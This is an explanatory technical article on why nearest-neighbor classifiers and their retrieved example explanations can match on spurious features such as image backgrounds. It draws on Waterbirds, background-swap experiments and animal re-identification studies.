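# Nearest-neighbor evidence that matches on spurious features instead of the labeled concept

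## How a classifier uses nearest training examples, and what a spurious match is

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new item by finding the most similar labeled examples and taking a vote among their labels. The technique long predates deep learning, but current versions compare items using a neural network, the encoder, which turns each picture or text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Two items count as similar when their embeddings are close together. The stored, labeled examples are called the memory (or, in papers on retrieval, the gallery or the database). The new item is the query, and its neighbors are the k stored examples closest to it, where the designer chooses k, anywhere from five to a few hundred.

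*Cross-modal learning for plankton recognition* (2026) applies the method to plankton, comparing each new sample with a gallery of labeled ones and taking the majority label among its nearest neighbors. Part of the appeal is that the neighbors are real examples, so the program can show them next to the query as the reason for its answer. For example, it can label a bird a kingfisher and show five kingfishers that it resembles. But those five may have matched because they sit on the same kind of riverbank as the query. A classifier that matches on riverbanks will do well as long as the kingfishers in its photographs are by rivers, but it will label a kingfisher in a garden as some garden bird.

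### From query to vote

To build the memory, the designer first runs every labeled example through the encoder once and stores its embedding with its label. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, using ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without labels. The encoder then stays fixed, and the designer can add a new class just by adding some labeled pictures of it to the memory. When Geirhos and colleagues added 64 classes this way, without further training, the system correctly labeled about 87% of new pictures from those classes.

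The program passes a query through the same encoder and measures how far its embedding lies from every stored one. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. If every vector has length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures rank the stored examples identically. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes rescaling embeddings to that length as common practice.

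The k closest examples then vote. In the plainest version each has one vote and the most frequent label wins. A common refinement gives closer neighbors more weight. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) computes the total for each class c as

$$w_c = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} \mathbf{1}(y_i = c)\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of k neighbors, $y_i$ is the label of neighbor i, and $s_i$ is its cosine similarity to the query. The factor $\mathbf{1}(y_i = c)$ is one if the neighbor has label c and zero otherwise. The class with the largest total wins, and dividing each total by the sum over all classes turns the totals into probabilities. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, sets how steeply the weight falls as similarity drops. At the usual value of 0.07, a neighbor close to the query counts about six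 times as much as one 30 degrees away, by the reckoning of *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019). That value has stuck. The 2018 paper used it with 200 neighbors, and *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) still uses it, with 20 neighbors from the full ImageNet training set.

How the votes are weighted matters little. On ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues got 83.2% accuracy with equal votes, 83.6% with the weighted formula, and 81.1% by copying the label of the single nearest example. So the outcome depends mostly on which examples lie close to the query, which the encoder determines.

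### Why the neighbors count as reasons

The idea of explaining a deep network's predictions with neighbors owes much to *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018). The method starts with a trained classifier and records the output of every layer for every training example. For a new query, it finds the 75 training examples with the closest outputs at each layer. For each candidate label, it counts how many of those examples carry a different label and compares that count with the counts for a held-out set of labeled examples. It then predicts the label with the best support. On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Later systems are often simpler. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, search only the last layer.

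Papernot and McDaniel argued that neighbors explain a decision in a form people can understand, because a neighbor is a picture, while a layer's output is thousands of numbers. A second argument is that when a classifier decides by its neighbors' votes alone, showing the neighbors shows what produced the answer. Geirhos and colleagues write that the neighbor set "clearly reveals which samples contributed to the decision", which is correct but narrow.

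If a network does not itself decide by a vote among neighbors, it takes evidence to show that the nearest training examples affect its predictions. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, tested this on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They deleted the 10% of its 1,666 training examples that the neighbor search retrieved most often, then retrained the model from scratch. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they deleted the same number at random. The retrieved examples therefore mattered to the model, but the test does not show which of their properties mattered.

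Some authors also treat agreement among the neighbors as a sign of quality. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, use the share of neighbors with the predicted label, which they call conformity, to measure how well the training data supports a prediction about a text. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), on finding malicious circuitry in chips, goes further and calls high agreement "trustworthy justification", reporting average agreement of 96.51%. Whether high agreement makes a justification trustworthy depends on what the neighbors have in common.

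### Waterbirds, landbirds and four kinds of stored example

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in front of a forest.

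The labeled concept, which is what the label is meant to name, is the kind of bird here. The background is a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in the collected data but is not part of the labeled concept. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) makes the same distinction between features that always belong to the object and features that only tend to occur with it, such as fingers in pictures of band-aids. Spurious features also occur in datasets that were not built to contain them. Singla and Feizi selected five influential features for each of 232 ImageNet classes and had crowdworkers judge them. The workers found at least one of the five to be spurious in 93 of the classes.

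A query is typical if its background is the usual one for its class, like a waterbird on water, and a counterexample if its background is the usual one for the other class, like a waterbird on land. Every example in the memory falls into one of four kinds relative to the query. The table shows how many of the 4,795 training pictures are of each kind, using the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023).

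| What the stored example shares with the query | Typical query: waterbird on water | Counterexample query: waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Label and background | 1,057 waterbirds on water | 56 waterbirds on land |
| Label only | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,057 waterbirds on water |
| Background only | 184 landbirds on water | 3,498 landbirds on land |
| Neither | 3,498 landbirds on land | 184 landbirds on water |

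Suppose an encoder's output depended only on the background. Every neighbor of a query would then have the same background as the query. In the memory, 98.4% of land pictures show landbirds and 85.2% of water pictures show waterbirds, so a vote among 20 neighbors would give "landbird" for nearly every query on land and "waterbird" for nearly every query on water. If the queries had the same mix of pictures as the memory, about 95% of these answers would be correct, even though the bird has no effect on them. For queries on land, about 98% of the neighbors would also agree with the answer, so a high agreement score would not rule out this failure. It would show only on the counterexample queries, nearly all of which the system would get wrong.

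Real encoders respond to both bird and background. With k set to 200, a picture of a waterbird on land has only 56 stored examples that match it on both, so at least 144 of its 200 neighbors must be other kinds of pictures. Whether those are waterbirds on water or landbirds on land depends on how much changing the bird moves the embedding compared with changing the background.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, measured how much class and background each affect similarity in UrbanCars, a set of vehicle pictures with two spurious features, the background and a second object in the scene. Two pictures of the same class on the same background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. With these averages and a temperature of 0.07, the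 voting formula gives a neighbor of the right class on the wrong background only about 7% more weight than a neighbor of the wrong class on the right background.

Averages over all pairs understate the problem because neighbors are the closest examples. Among all 16 million pairs of training pictures from different classes, 18.1% shared at least one spurious feature, but this rose to 94.8% among the 986 pairs above a high similarity threshold. UrbanCars is designed to provoke this failure, so the percentage will not carry over to ordinary datasets, but it does show that the place to look for spurious matches is among the wrong-class examples an encoder places nearest. These distances depend on how the encoder is trained.

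Ordinary classifiers, which don't use a neighbor vote, have the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and got 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Much of the work on spurious features reports this second figure, called worst-group accuracy.

### A visible vote and a hidden reason for closeness

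A spurious match is a neighbor that comes up mainly because it shares a spurious feature with the query. The table cannot establish whether a match is spurious, because that depends on why the neighbor came up. When a landbird on land comes up for a waterbird on land, the shared background is the obvious explanation, but the two birds might have the same color and posture. A waterbird on water that comes up for another waterbird on water is harder to judge, because it matches on both label and background and votes for the right answer. It may still be a spurious match if it came up because of the lake and any other bird on that lake would have come up just as readily.

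Not every misleading resemblance is spurious in this sense. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained encoders only on abstract patterns generated by code. Given a picture of a weighing balance, one encoder retrieved an image with similar-looking regions but the wrong label. It had matched the metal, dial face and pointer as separate patches, not as parts of one object. This failure to represent the object can happen even when metal and dials are not correlated with any particular label.

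A prediction's nearest neighbors can fit several explanations equally well, as a demonstration by Papernot and McDaniel shows. They took a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium, which a widely used network labels "basketball". Its ten nearest training pictures in that class showed basketball players, seven black and three white. Earlier work by other researchers had treated the error as a sign of racial bias, but the pictures also shared a ball of similar color in the air, and often white clothing and the position of the arms. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbors became white tennis players, dressed in white, on green lawns, with a hand raised. They concluded from this change that the ball probably contributed to the first label, but they did not rule out skin color.

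Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) also change one thing and search again in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*. They run the same search on three versions of each picture: the whole image, the animal alone, and an image without the animal's surface, which leaves only the background or the outline. On StripeSpotter, a set of zebra photographs, one encoder found the right individual for 96.6% of whole images, 96.5% of images with the animal alone and 3.3% of images without its surface. Chance would give 3.0%, so the matches evidently depend on the zebra itself.

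Editing the memory does not solve the problem. A designer can quickly delete a bad neighbor, but the next-closest example takes its place, as determined by the same encoder. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the encoder is itself a trained model, and that removing something from it is not easy.

### Spurious relative to which label

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the labels. If the Waterbirds pictures were labeled "water scene" and "forest scene" instead of by type of bird, the background would be the labeled concept and the bird would be the spurious feature. The pictures, the encoder and the distances between embeddings would stay the same, but neighbors that were spurious matches under the bird labels would now be good evidence.

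Whether a match on coat pattern is spurious depends on the label. In *Towards Individual Grevy's Zebra Identification via Deep 3D Fitting and Metric Learning*, Stennett, Rubenstein and Burghardt (2022) used nearest neighbors to identify individual zebras, a task for which the encoder should respond to stripes. Their accuracy was 32.4% with whole photographs, 48.0% with crops of the animal's back and hindquarters, and 56.8% when they fitted a 3D model to the animal and extracted the coat pattern from the model's surface. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 74 pictures of 37 animals, but accuracy rose as they isolated the coat. If the label is the class of object, the same sensitivity to stripes can mislead the classifier, since a chair with a zebra-print cover may retrieve zebras.

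Upadhyay and colleagues decide for each dataset whether their scoring should count a match on body outline as spurious. They base this on what identifies the animal, and they decide before looking at any encoder's results. Outline counts as a shortcut for species whose members people tell apart by their markings, because two leopards in the same pose have much the same silhouette. It counts as legitimate evidence for whales, which people recognize by the shape of the tail fluke.

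## How a learned similarity comes to weigh the wrong feature

To train an encoder, the designer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the encoder does on some task. A program then adjusts the encoder's weights in many small steps to lower the loss. The loss doesn't distinguish the labeled concept from a spurious feature, so if responding to the background lowers the loss, training will make the encoder respond to the background. Pictures with the same background then get similar embeddings and turn up as each other's neighbors.

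### What lowers the loss in each kind of training

A classifier turns a picture into an embedding, and its final linear layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Many encoders are classifiers with that layer removed. During training, the loss is low when the correct class gets a high score. In Waterbirds, a training step that moves the embedding of every water picture slightly in the "waterbird" direction lowers the loss on 1,057 waterbirds and raises it on 184 landbirds. The 56 waterbirds on land have the opposite effect, but they are too few to cancel it. After many such steps, the embeddings of pictures with water lie closer together, whichever bird they show.

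Metric learning trains the distances directly, with a loss that falls when two pictures with the same label move closer together or two with different labels move apart. The distances can still come to depend on the background if it correlates with the label. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, and 95% of each has its usual background while the rest has the other class's. Then 90.5% of same-class pairs share a background (0.95² + 0.05²), compared with 9.5% of pairs from different classes (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). An encoder that responded only to the background would therefore give the desired result for about nine pairs in ten.

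The choice of loss seems to matter little. Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, compared three losses that rank pictures by similarity with two adapted from classification, and all five left the encoder about equally sensitive to the background. The dataset mattered much more, and the sensitivity was strongest on eBay product photographs, where each class holds the pictures from one listing. Kobs and Hotho suggest this is because sellers often photograph a product in one setting, so the setting also identifies the product.

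Image-text models such as CLIP learn from captions instead of class labels. They have one encoder for pictures and one for text, and the loss is low when a picture's embedding is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Anything in the picture that helps single out its caption therefore lowers the loss. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why CLIP responds so strongly to printed text and faces. They split the similarity of two pictures into contributions from pairs of regions and found that, in the fish photographs they examined, CLIP's similarity came from people's faces and hardly at all from the fish. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects the same kind of training to reports that CLIP gives pictures with different meanings unreasonably similar embeddings.

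Self-supervised models use neither labels nor captions. In a common method, the program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it at random and shifting its colors. It then trains the encoder to place the two copies close together and away from copies of other pictures. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, write this loss, up to a constant factor, as

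$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\;+\;\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of two copies of one picture, $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and $n$ is the batch size. The temperature $\tau$ plays much the same part as in the voting formula. The first term falls as the two copies of a picture come together, and the second falls as embeddings in general spread out. A feature lowers both terms if it survives the alterations and differs from picture to picture. Whether it has anything to do with the object makes no difference.

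The choice of alterations therefore strongly affects what the encoder learns. Cropping leaves a picture's overall colors mostly intact, so with cropping alone an encoder can match the copies by color and learn much less about the object. To prevent this, designers also shift the colors. Kauffmann and colleagues found that two self-supervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded strongly to people in the middle of a picture. They attribute this to random cropping, which tends to keep a person in the center within the frame.

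Chen and colleagues tested how easily one feature that survives the alterations can keep an encoder from learning others. They added a random number to each picture as extra channels beside red, green and blue, and left those channels unaltered. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning useful features of the picture itself. The extra bits did much less harm to a network of the same size that learned by reconstructing its input, which suggests that the matching loss was responsible.

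In another test, each training picture showed two handwritten digits. When both were 20 pixels wide, a linear classifier on the embeddings could identify either digit with 98.7% accuracy. When the second digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, barely above the 16.5% of an untrained network. A network trained with labels still reached 99.0% on the small digit. The researchers acknowledge that these datasets are artificial, but they show that a feature can be plainly visible in every training picture and still be almost absent from the embedding.

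Temperature also affects which features the encoder learns. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) reports that a high temperature, which makes the task of telling pictures apart easier, gave embeddings that captured color well but shape and texture poorly. Making the task harder shifted learning toward other features, but some features were still lost.

Earlier self-supervised tasks had the same weakness. In one, the program rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the encoder to predict the angle, in the hope that this requires recognizing the object. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, added a small arrow to one corner of each training picture, so the encoder could predict the angle from the arrow alone. A classifier trained on the resulting embeddings sorted pictures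 into ten classes with 17.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% when the training pictures had no arrows. In real photographs, a watermark can also reveal the angle, because lettering has a right way up. Color fringes from the camera lens can similarly reveal where in a picture a patch came from.

Minderer and colleagues define a shortcut as an easily learned feature that solves the training task and so lets the network stop learning. They add that nobody can know in advance which shortcuts are safe to remove, since a later task might require detecting one, such as a watermark.

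### Easy features take up more of the embedding

These losses explain how a spurious feature enters an embedding, but its effect on the neighbors also depends on how large it becomes there. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of shapes with different colors and textures and made two of these features predict the label perfectly. When those two were color and shape, color could be recovered almost perfectly from the trained network's upper layers. Shape was much less recoverable, and in some layers it was harder to recover than before training. The networks generally represented color more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. The features followed the same order in how easily a classifier could read them from a network with random weights.

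A network can rely more on a spurious feature even when that feature is the worse predictor. In a second experiment, with strings of ones and zeros as inputs, the network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a difficult feature that matched it 90% of the time.

In these experiments the features compete to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by training a network to output two unrelated features separately. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new data. But in the layer just before the outputs, which corresponds to the embedding, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance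 (the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean). A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), put the shares at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

These shares matter because a feature's share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance between two random examples. Suppose the total variance is 1, with 50% from the easy feature and 5% from the hard one, and each feature splits the examples in half and is unrelated to everything else in the embedding. Two examples that agree on both features then have an average squared distance of 0.9. If they disagree only on the hard feature, it is 1.1, and if they disagree only on the easy one, it is 2.9. A neighbor search on this embedding will mostly return examples that share the easy feature, even if the labels are based on the hard one and the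 network can predict it without error.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

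The bias toward easy features has exceptions. In pictures of single objects, Lampinen and colleagues found that the ResNet, a widely used type of image network, gave more variance to shape than to color, although it learned color first. In pictures with three objects and simpler labels, it favored color and texture again. So it is not safe to assume that a simple feature dominates a particular encoder without measuring it.

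### A worked example of additive similarity

One way to describe the effect on retrieval is to treat an embedding as a sum of perpendicular parts: one for the labeled concept, one for the spurious feature and one for everything else. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$, measured as a dot product, is then a sum as well:

$$u\cdot v = u_{\text{label}}\cdot v_{\text{label}} + u_{\text{spurious}}\cdot v_{\text{spurious}} + u_{\text{rest}}\cdot v_{\text{rest}}$$

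Real embeddings approximately fit this description. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that embeddings from image-text models (CLIP and SigLIP) and self-supervised ones (DINO) were partly sums of separate contributions from each concept, and that these contributions were nearly perpendicular.

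Psychologists have long modeled similarity as a weighted sum of the features two things share. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) applies such a model to the features of a deep network and learns the weights from human judgments of similarity. A plain nearest-neighbor search has no fitted weights, so each feature has whatever influence the encoder's training gave it.

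The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real encoder. Suppose that the similarity between a query and a stored example is

$$s = 0.10\,L + 0.15\,S + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, $S$ is 1 if the spurious features match and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. The spurious feature thus counts for one and a half times as much as the label. This is somewhat worse than in the UrbanCars measurements by Mertia and colleagues, where changing the background and changing the class lowered similarity by about the same amount.

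The memory holds two classes with 1,000 examples each, and 95% of the examples in each class have that class's usual spurious feature. The neighbors are all examples whose similarity to the query is above 0.25. Examples that match the query on both the label and the spurious feature have an average similarity of 0.25, so half of them are neighbors. Examples that match only on the spurious feature average 0.15, so they are neighbors only when noise raises their similarity by more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.28% of the time. Examples that match only on the label average 0.10, so the noise must exceed three standard deviations, which happens 0.135% of the time.

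| What the stored example shares with the query | Chance of exceeding 0.25 | Typical query: stored → expected neighbors | Counterexample query: stored → expected neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and spurious feature | 50% | 950 → 475.0 | 50 → 25.0 |
| Label only | 0.135% | 50 → 0.1 | 950 → 1.3 |
| Spurious feature only | 2.28% | 50 → 1.1 | 950 → 21.6 |
| Neither | under 0.0001% | 950 → 0.0 | 50 → 0.0 |

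Of the typical query's 476.2 expected neighbors, 475.1 (99.8%) have the right label, compared with 26.3 of 47.9 (55%) for the counterexample query. The encoder and the memory are the same in both cases, but 950 stored examples match the counterexample query on the spurious feature alone, so even a small chance of each becoming a neighbor produces almost as many wrong neighbors as right ones. About 97% of the counterexample query's neighbors share its spurious feature.

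With 55% of neighbors correctly labeled, a vote would still usually give the right answer, but the fixed cutoff makes the result look better than it would in most systems, which take a fixed number of neighbors. The cutoff of 0.25 gives the counterexample query only about 48. To find around 200, the search has to accept similarities down to about 0.20. It then returns about 214 examples, of which only 30% have the right label, so the vote gives the wrong answer. The typical query stays at 99% with the same lower cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 0.30 leaves the counterexample query with about nine neighbors, 86% of them with the right label. In this model, the few examples that match the query on both the concept and the spurious feature rank first, and the spurious matches increasingly outnumber them as k grows.

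### Why distance is more exposed than a linear layer

Many systems put a linear layer on a fixed encoder instead of a neighbor vote. The layer computes the score for a class as $w\cdot z + b$, where $z$ is the embedding, $w$ holds one weight for each of its numbers, and $b$ is a constant. Splitting the embedding into the same three parts gives

$$w\cdot z = w_{\text{label}}\cdot z_{\text{label}} + w_{\text{spurious}}\cdot z_{\text{spurious}} + w_{\text{rest}}\cdot z_{\text{rest}}$$

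If $w_{\text{spurious}}$ is zero, the spurious feature has no effect on the score, however much of the variance it takes up. Squared distance has no such setting:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = \lVert u_{\text{label}}-v_{\text{label}}\rVert^2 + \lVert u_{\text{spurious}}-v_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 + \lVert u_{\text{rest}}-v_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2$$

A neighbor search counts every part of the embedding at full size, so to get the same protection, the designer has to change the embedding itself. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the spurious part, then replacing $z$ with $(I - VV^\top)z$ removes that part. Finding $V$ is the hard step, because when birds and backgrounds are correlated in the data, a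 classifier that learns to predict the background also uses the bird. Removing everything the classifier relies on therefore removes some of the labeled concept too.

A linear layer can only ignore the spurious feature if the embedding also contains the labeled concept. It often does, since networks that learn from data with a spurious correlation tend to pick up both. But training will not necessarily find the weights that ignore the spurious part. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that fitted linear layers also lean toward directions with high variance. The reason is that the usual training method favors small weights. A direction in which the embeddings vary little needs a large weight to affect the score, so a layer that uses it pays a higher penalty. Written in terms of each direction's effect $v_k$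 on the score and its variance $\lambda_k$, the penalty is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

so the same effect costs ten times as much in a direction with a tenth of the variance. Whitening is a transformation that rescales the embedding so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this preference. On Waterbirds it raised the linear layer's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it made no significant difference, possibly because the spurious feature there, a negation word, is not one of the high-variance directions.

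Other experiments show linear layers using spurious features that they could have ignored. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranks the numbers in a ResNet's embedding by how much they depend on the background. A linear model given only the 50 that depended on it least had higher worst-group accuracy than one given all of them. The gain was much smaller with DINOv2, where no individual numbers stood out as spurious. In the 2024 experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, classifiers trained on an embedding relied more on the easy feature when both features were strong and equally good predictors of the new label.

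The linear layer's advantage is that its weights can change in response to data. If the designer fits it on enough counterexamples, or upweights the few available, relying on the spurious feature raises the loss, so training reduces that feature's weight. Adding counterexamples to a memory makes it more likely that a query has a neighbor matching both its labeled concept and its spurious feature, but doesn't change any distances. The two methods are most likely to disagree on counterexample queries, when the labeled concept is in the embedding but accounts for little of its variance.

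Ordinary tests may not reveal this. *SINCERE* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, accuracy differed by less than 0.6 percentage points between a linear classifier and a neighbor vote. Neither test scores typical queries and counterexamples separately. If most queries are typical, both methods can do well while relying on different features.

*Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) compares a neighbor vote with a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 as the length of the embedding varies. With 50 numbers per picture, the vote was more accurate, at 74.7% against 69.0%. The vote improved to 79.4% at 500 numbers and then fell to 75.2% at 8,192, while the linear classifier reached 80.4%. A plausible reason is that many of the added directions had little to do with the label, and the linear classifier could give them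 low weights while the distance counted them all. The experiment did not test whether any of those directions were spurious. They need not have been, because variation unrelated to any label can also change which examples lie nearest.

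## Neighbors that match on the background

Kobs and Hotho gave an early direct demonstration of spurious matches. They trained an encoder on eBay product photographs and searched for a bicycle's nearest neighbors twice, first against a white studio backdrop and then with a brick wall edited in. Every neighbor had a white background in the first search and a brick-like pattern in the second. The bicycle was the same in both pictures, so the background must account for the change.

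### Swapping every background

To measure how often this happens, Kobs and Hotho also swapped the backgrounds in three whole test sets: car models (Cars196), bird species (CUB200) and eBay products (Stanford Online Products). They trained encoders on some of the classes in each dataset and tested them on the rest. They used a separate network to find the main object in each test picture, then pasted the object onto a random choice from 100 stock photographs of backgrounds such as plain colors, gradients and abstract patterns. They did this five times and averaged the results.

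Their score, mean average precision at R, looks only at a query's R nearest neighbors, where R is the number of other test pictures with the query's label. For one query it is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}(y_i=y)\,P(i)$$

where $y$ is the query's label, $y_i$ is the label of its i-th neighbor, and $P(i)$ is the share of the first i neighbors with the right label. Averaged over all queries, the score is 100% if every query's R nearest neighbors have its label, which makes it a demanding measure.

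For encoders trained with a contrastive loss, a form of metric learning, the swap lowered the score from 15.22% to 13.31% on cars, from 20.27% to 12.47% on birds, and from 37.98% to 4.17% on products. The other four losses gave similar results. Kobs and Hotho put the relative drops at about 20%, 40% and 85%, although their figures for cars give drops of 13% to 16%.

They attribute the order to how strongly the background correlates with the label in each dataset. People photograph each car model in many different places, so the background does little to identify it. Birds appear in their natural habitats, which at least separates waterbirds from landbirds. In eBay photos, the background often identifies the product.

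The test is also harsher on the products because there are few pictures of each one. Stanford Online Products has about 60,000 test pictures of about 11,000 products. With 100 replacement backgrounds, each query shares its new background with about 600 other pictures, but only about four others show the same product. Even a mild response to the background could fill the top ranks with wrong items. The masks also cut away up to 10% of the object in the samples Kobs and Hotho checked by hand.

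Two other results suggest that these problems do not explain most of the drop. Encoders trained on pictures with replaced backgrounds scored 24.09% on the swapped products, so the products were still recognizable in them. Kobs and Hotho also measured which pixels the embedding was most sensitive to in the original pictures, without swapping anything. If the object covers a share $f$ of the picture and accounts for a share $a$ of the sensitivity, their score is

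$$\frac{a-f}{1-f}$$

This measure is 1 if the encoder is sensitive only to the object and 0 if its sensitivity is spread evenly over the picture. It averaged about 0.5 for cars, 0.25 for birds and 0.07 to 0.13 for products, so for products the encoder was hardly more sensitive to the object than to its surroundings. The datasets rank in the same order as in the swap test.

### Searching with the animal hidden

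Another approach is to hide part of each picture and test what the encoder can still match, as Upadhyay and colleagues did with the StripeSpotter zebras. They applied this method, Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval, to 34 datasets for identifying individual animals, using masks for about 457,000 pictures. In one view they covered the background with a plain fill, and in another they covered the animal. They treated the query and every picture in the memory alike, then checked whether the nearest neighbor showed the same individual as the query.

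Raw success rates are hard to compare between datasets, because guessing works better when there are few individuals. So the method first computes the chance rate $R_{\text{rand}}$, which is the share of the memory that shows the query's individual, averaged over queries. It then takes the success rate $R_T$ for each view T and keeps only the part above chance:

$$S_T=\max(0,\;R_T-R_{\text{rand}})$$

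Two scores follow. The first, also called CFR, is

$$\mathrm{CFR}=\frac{\min(S_{\text{full}},\,S_{\text{animal}})}{1-R_{\text{rand}}}$$

which is high only if the encoder finds the right individual both from full images and from the animal alone. The other is the shortcut signal indicator,

$$\mathrm{SSI}=\min\left(1,\;\frac{S_{\text{shortcut}}}{S_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{shortcut}}$ comes from pictures without the animal's surface. An SSI near one means that these pictures identify the individual about as well as the full image does.

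The table shows some contrasting results, all in percentages. DINOv3 is a general-purpose self-supervised model, while MiewID and MegaDescriptor are encoders trained to identify individual animals.

| Dataset and encoder | Chance | Full image | Animal only | Shortcut view | CFR | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saimaa seals, DINOv3 | 0.7 | 46.6 | 24.4 | 39.1 | 24 | 84 |
| StripeSpotter zebras, DINOv3 | 3.0 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 3.2 | 81 | 0 |
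| Amur tigers, MiewID | 1.2 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 91 | 91 |
| Humpback whales, MiewID | 0.1 | 88.8 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 84 | 81 |
| Humpback whales, MegaDescriptor | 0.1 | 88.2 | 84.8 | 28.4 | 85 | 32 |

DINOv3 identified the right seal more often from images with the seal removed than from images of the seal alone. People tell Saimaa seals apart by the rings on their fur, so someone who saw the neighbors for a full image would probably assume the rings had matched. The zebra matches depended almost entirely on the animal.

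Part of this contrast comes from how the datasets were made. The zebra pictures are cropped to the animal's flank and contain little background, while the seal pictures were taken from boats and by automatic cameras and include more of the scene. The encoder also matters. On the same seal pictures, a version of MegaDescriptor that had not trained on them found the right seal 36.7% of the time from full images, 28.3% from the seal alone and 28.9% with the seal removed.

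Full-image accuracy can hide such differences between encoders. MiewID and MegaDescriptor were almost equally accurate on full humpback images, but with the whale's surface removed, MiewID still identified the right individual 72.1% of the time, compared with only 28.4% for MegaDescriptor.

### What an outline can reveal

The shortcut view fills in the animal with a plain color, but it still shows the animal's outline, pose and position in the frame. To see how much the outline contributes, Upadhyay and colleagues also searched with black silhouettes on a plain fill. On leopards, MiewID found the right individual from the silhouette alone 24.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. This is probably because several pictures from one sighting show the same animal in the same pose.

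The formula for $S_{\text{shortcut}}$ depends on whether the animal's outline counts as a shortcut for the species. In the 15 datasets where it does, $S_{\text{shortcut}}$ is the larger of the results for the animal-removed view and the silhouette. In three whale and dolphin datasets, the outline counts as evidence, so Upadhyay and colleagues use only the animal-removed view and report the silhouette separately. They class the other 16 datasets as ambiguous and report both versions.

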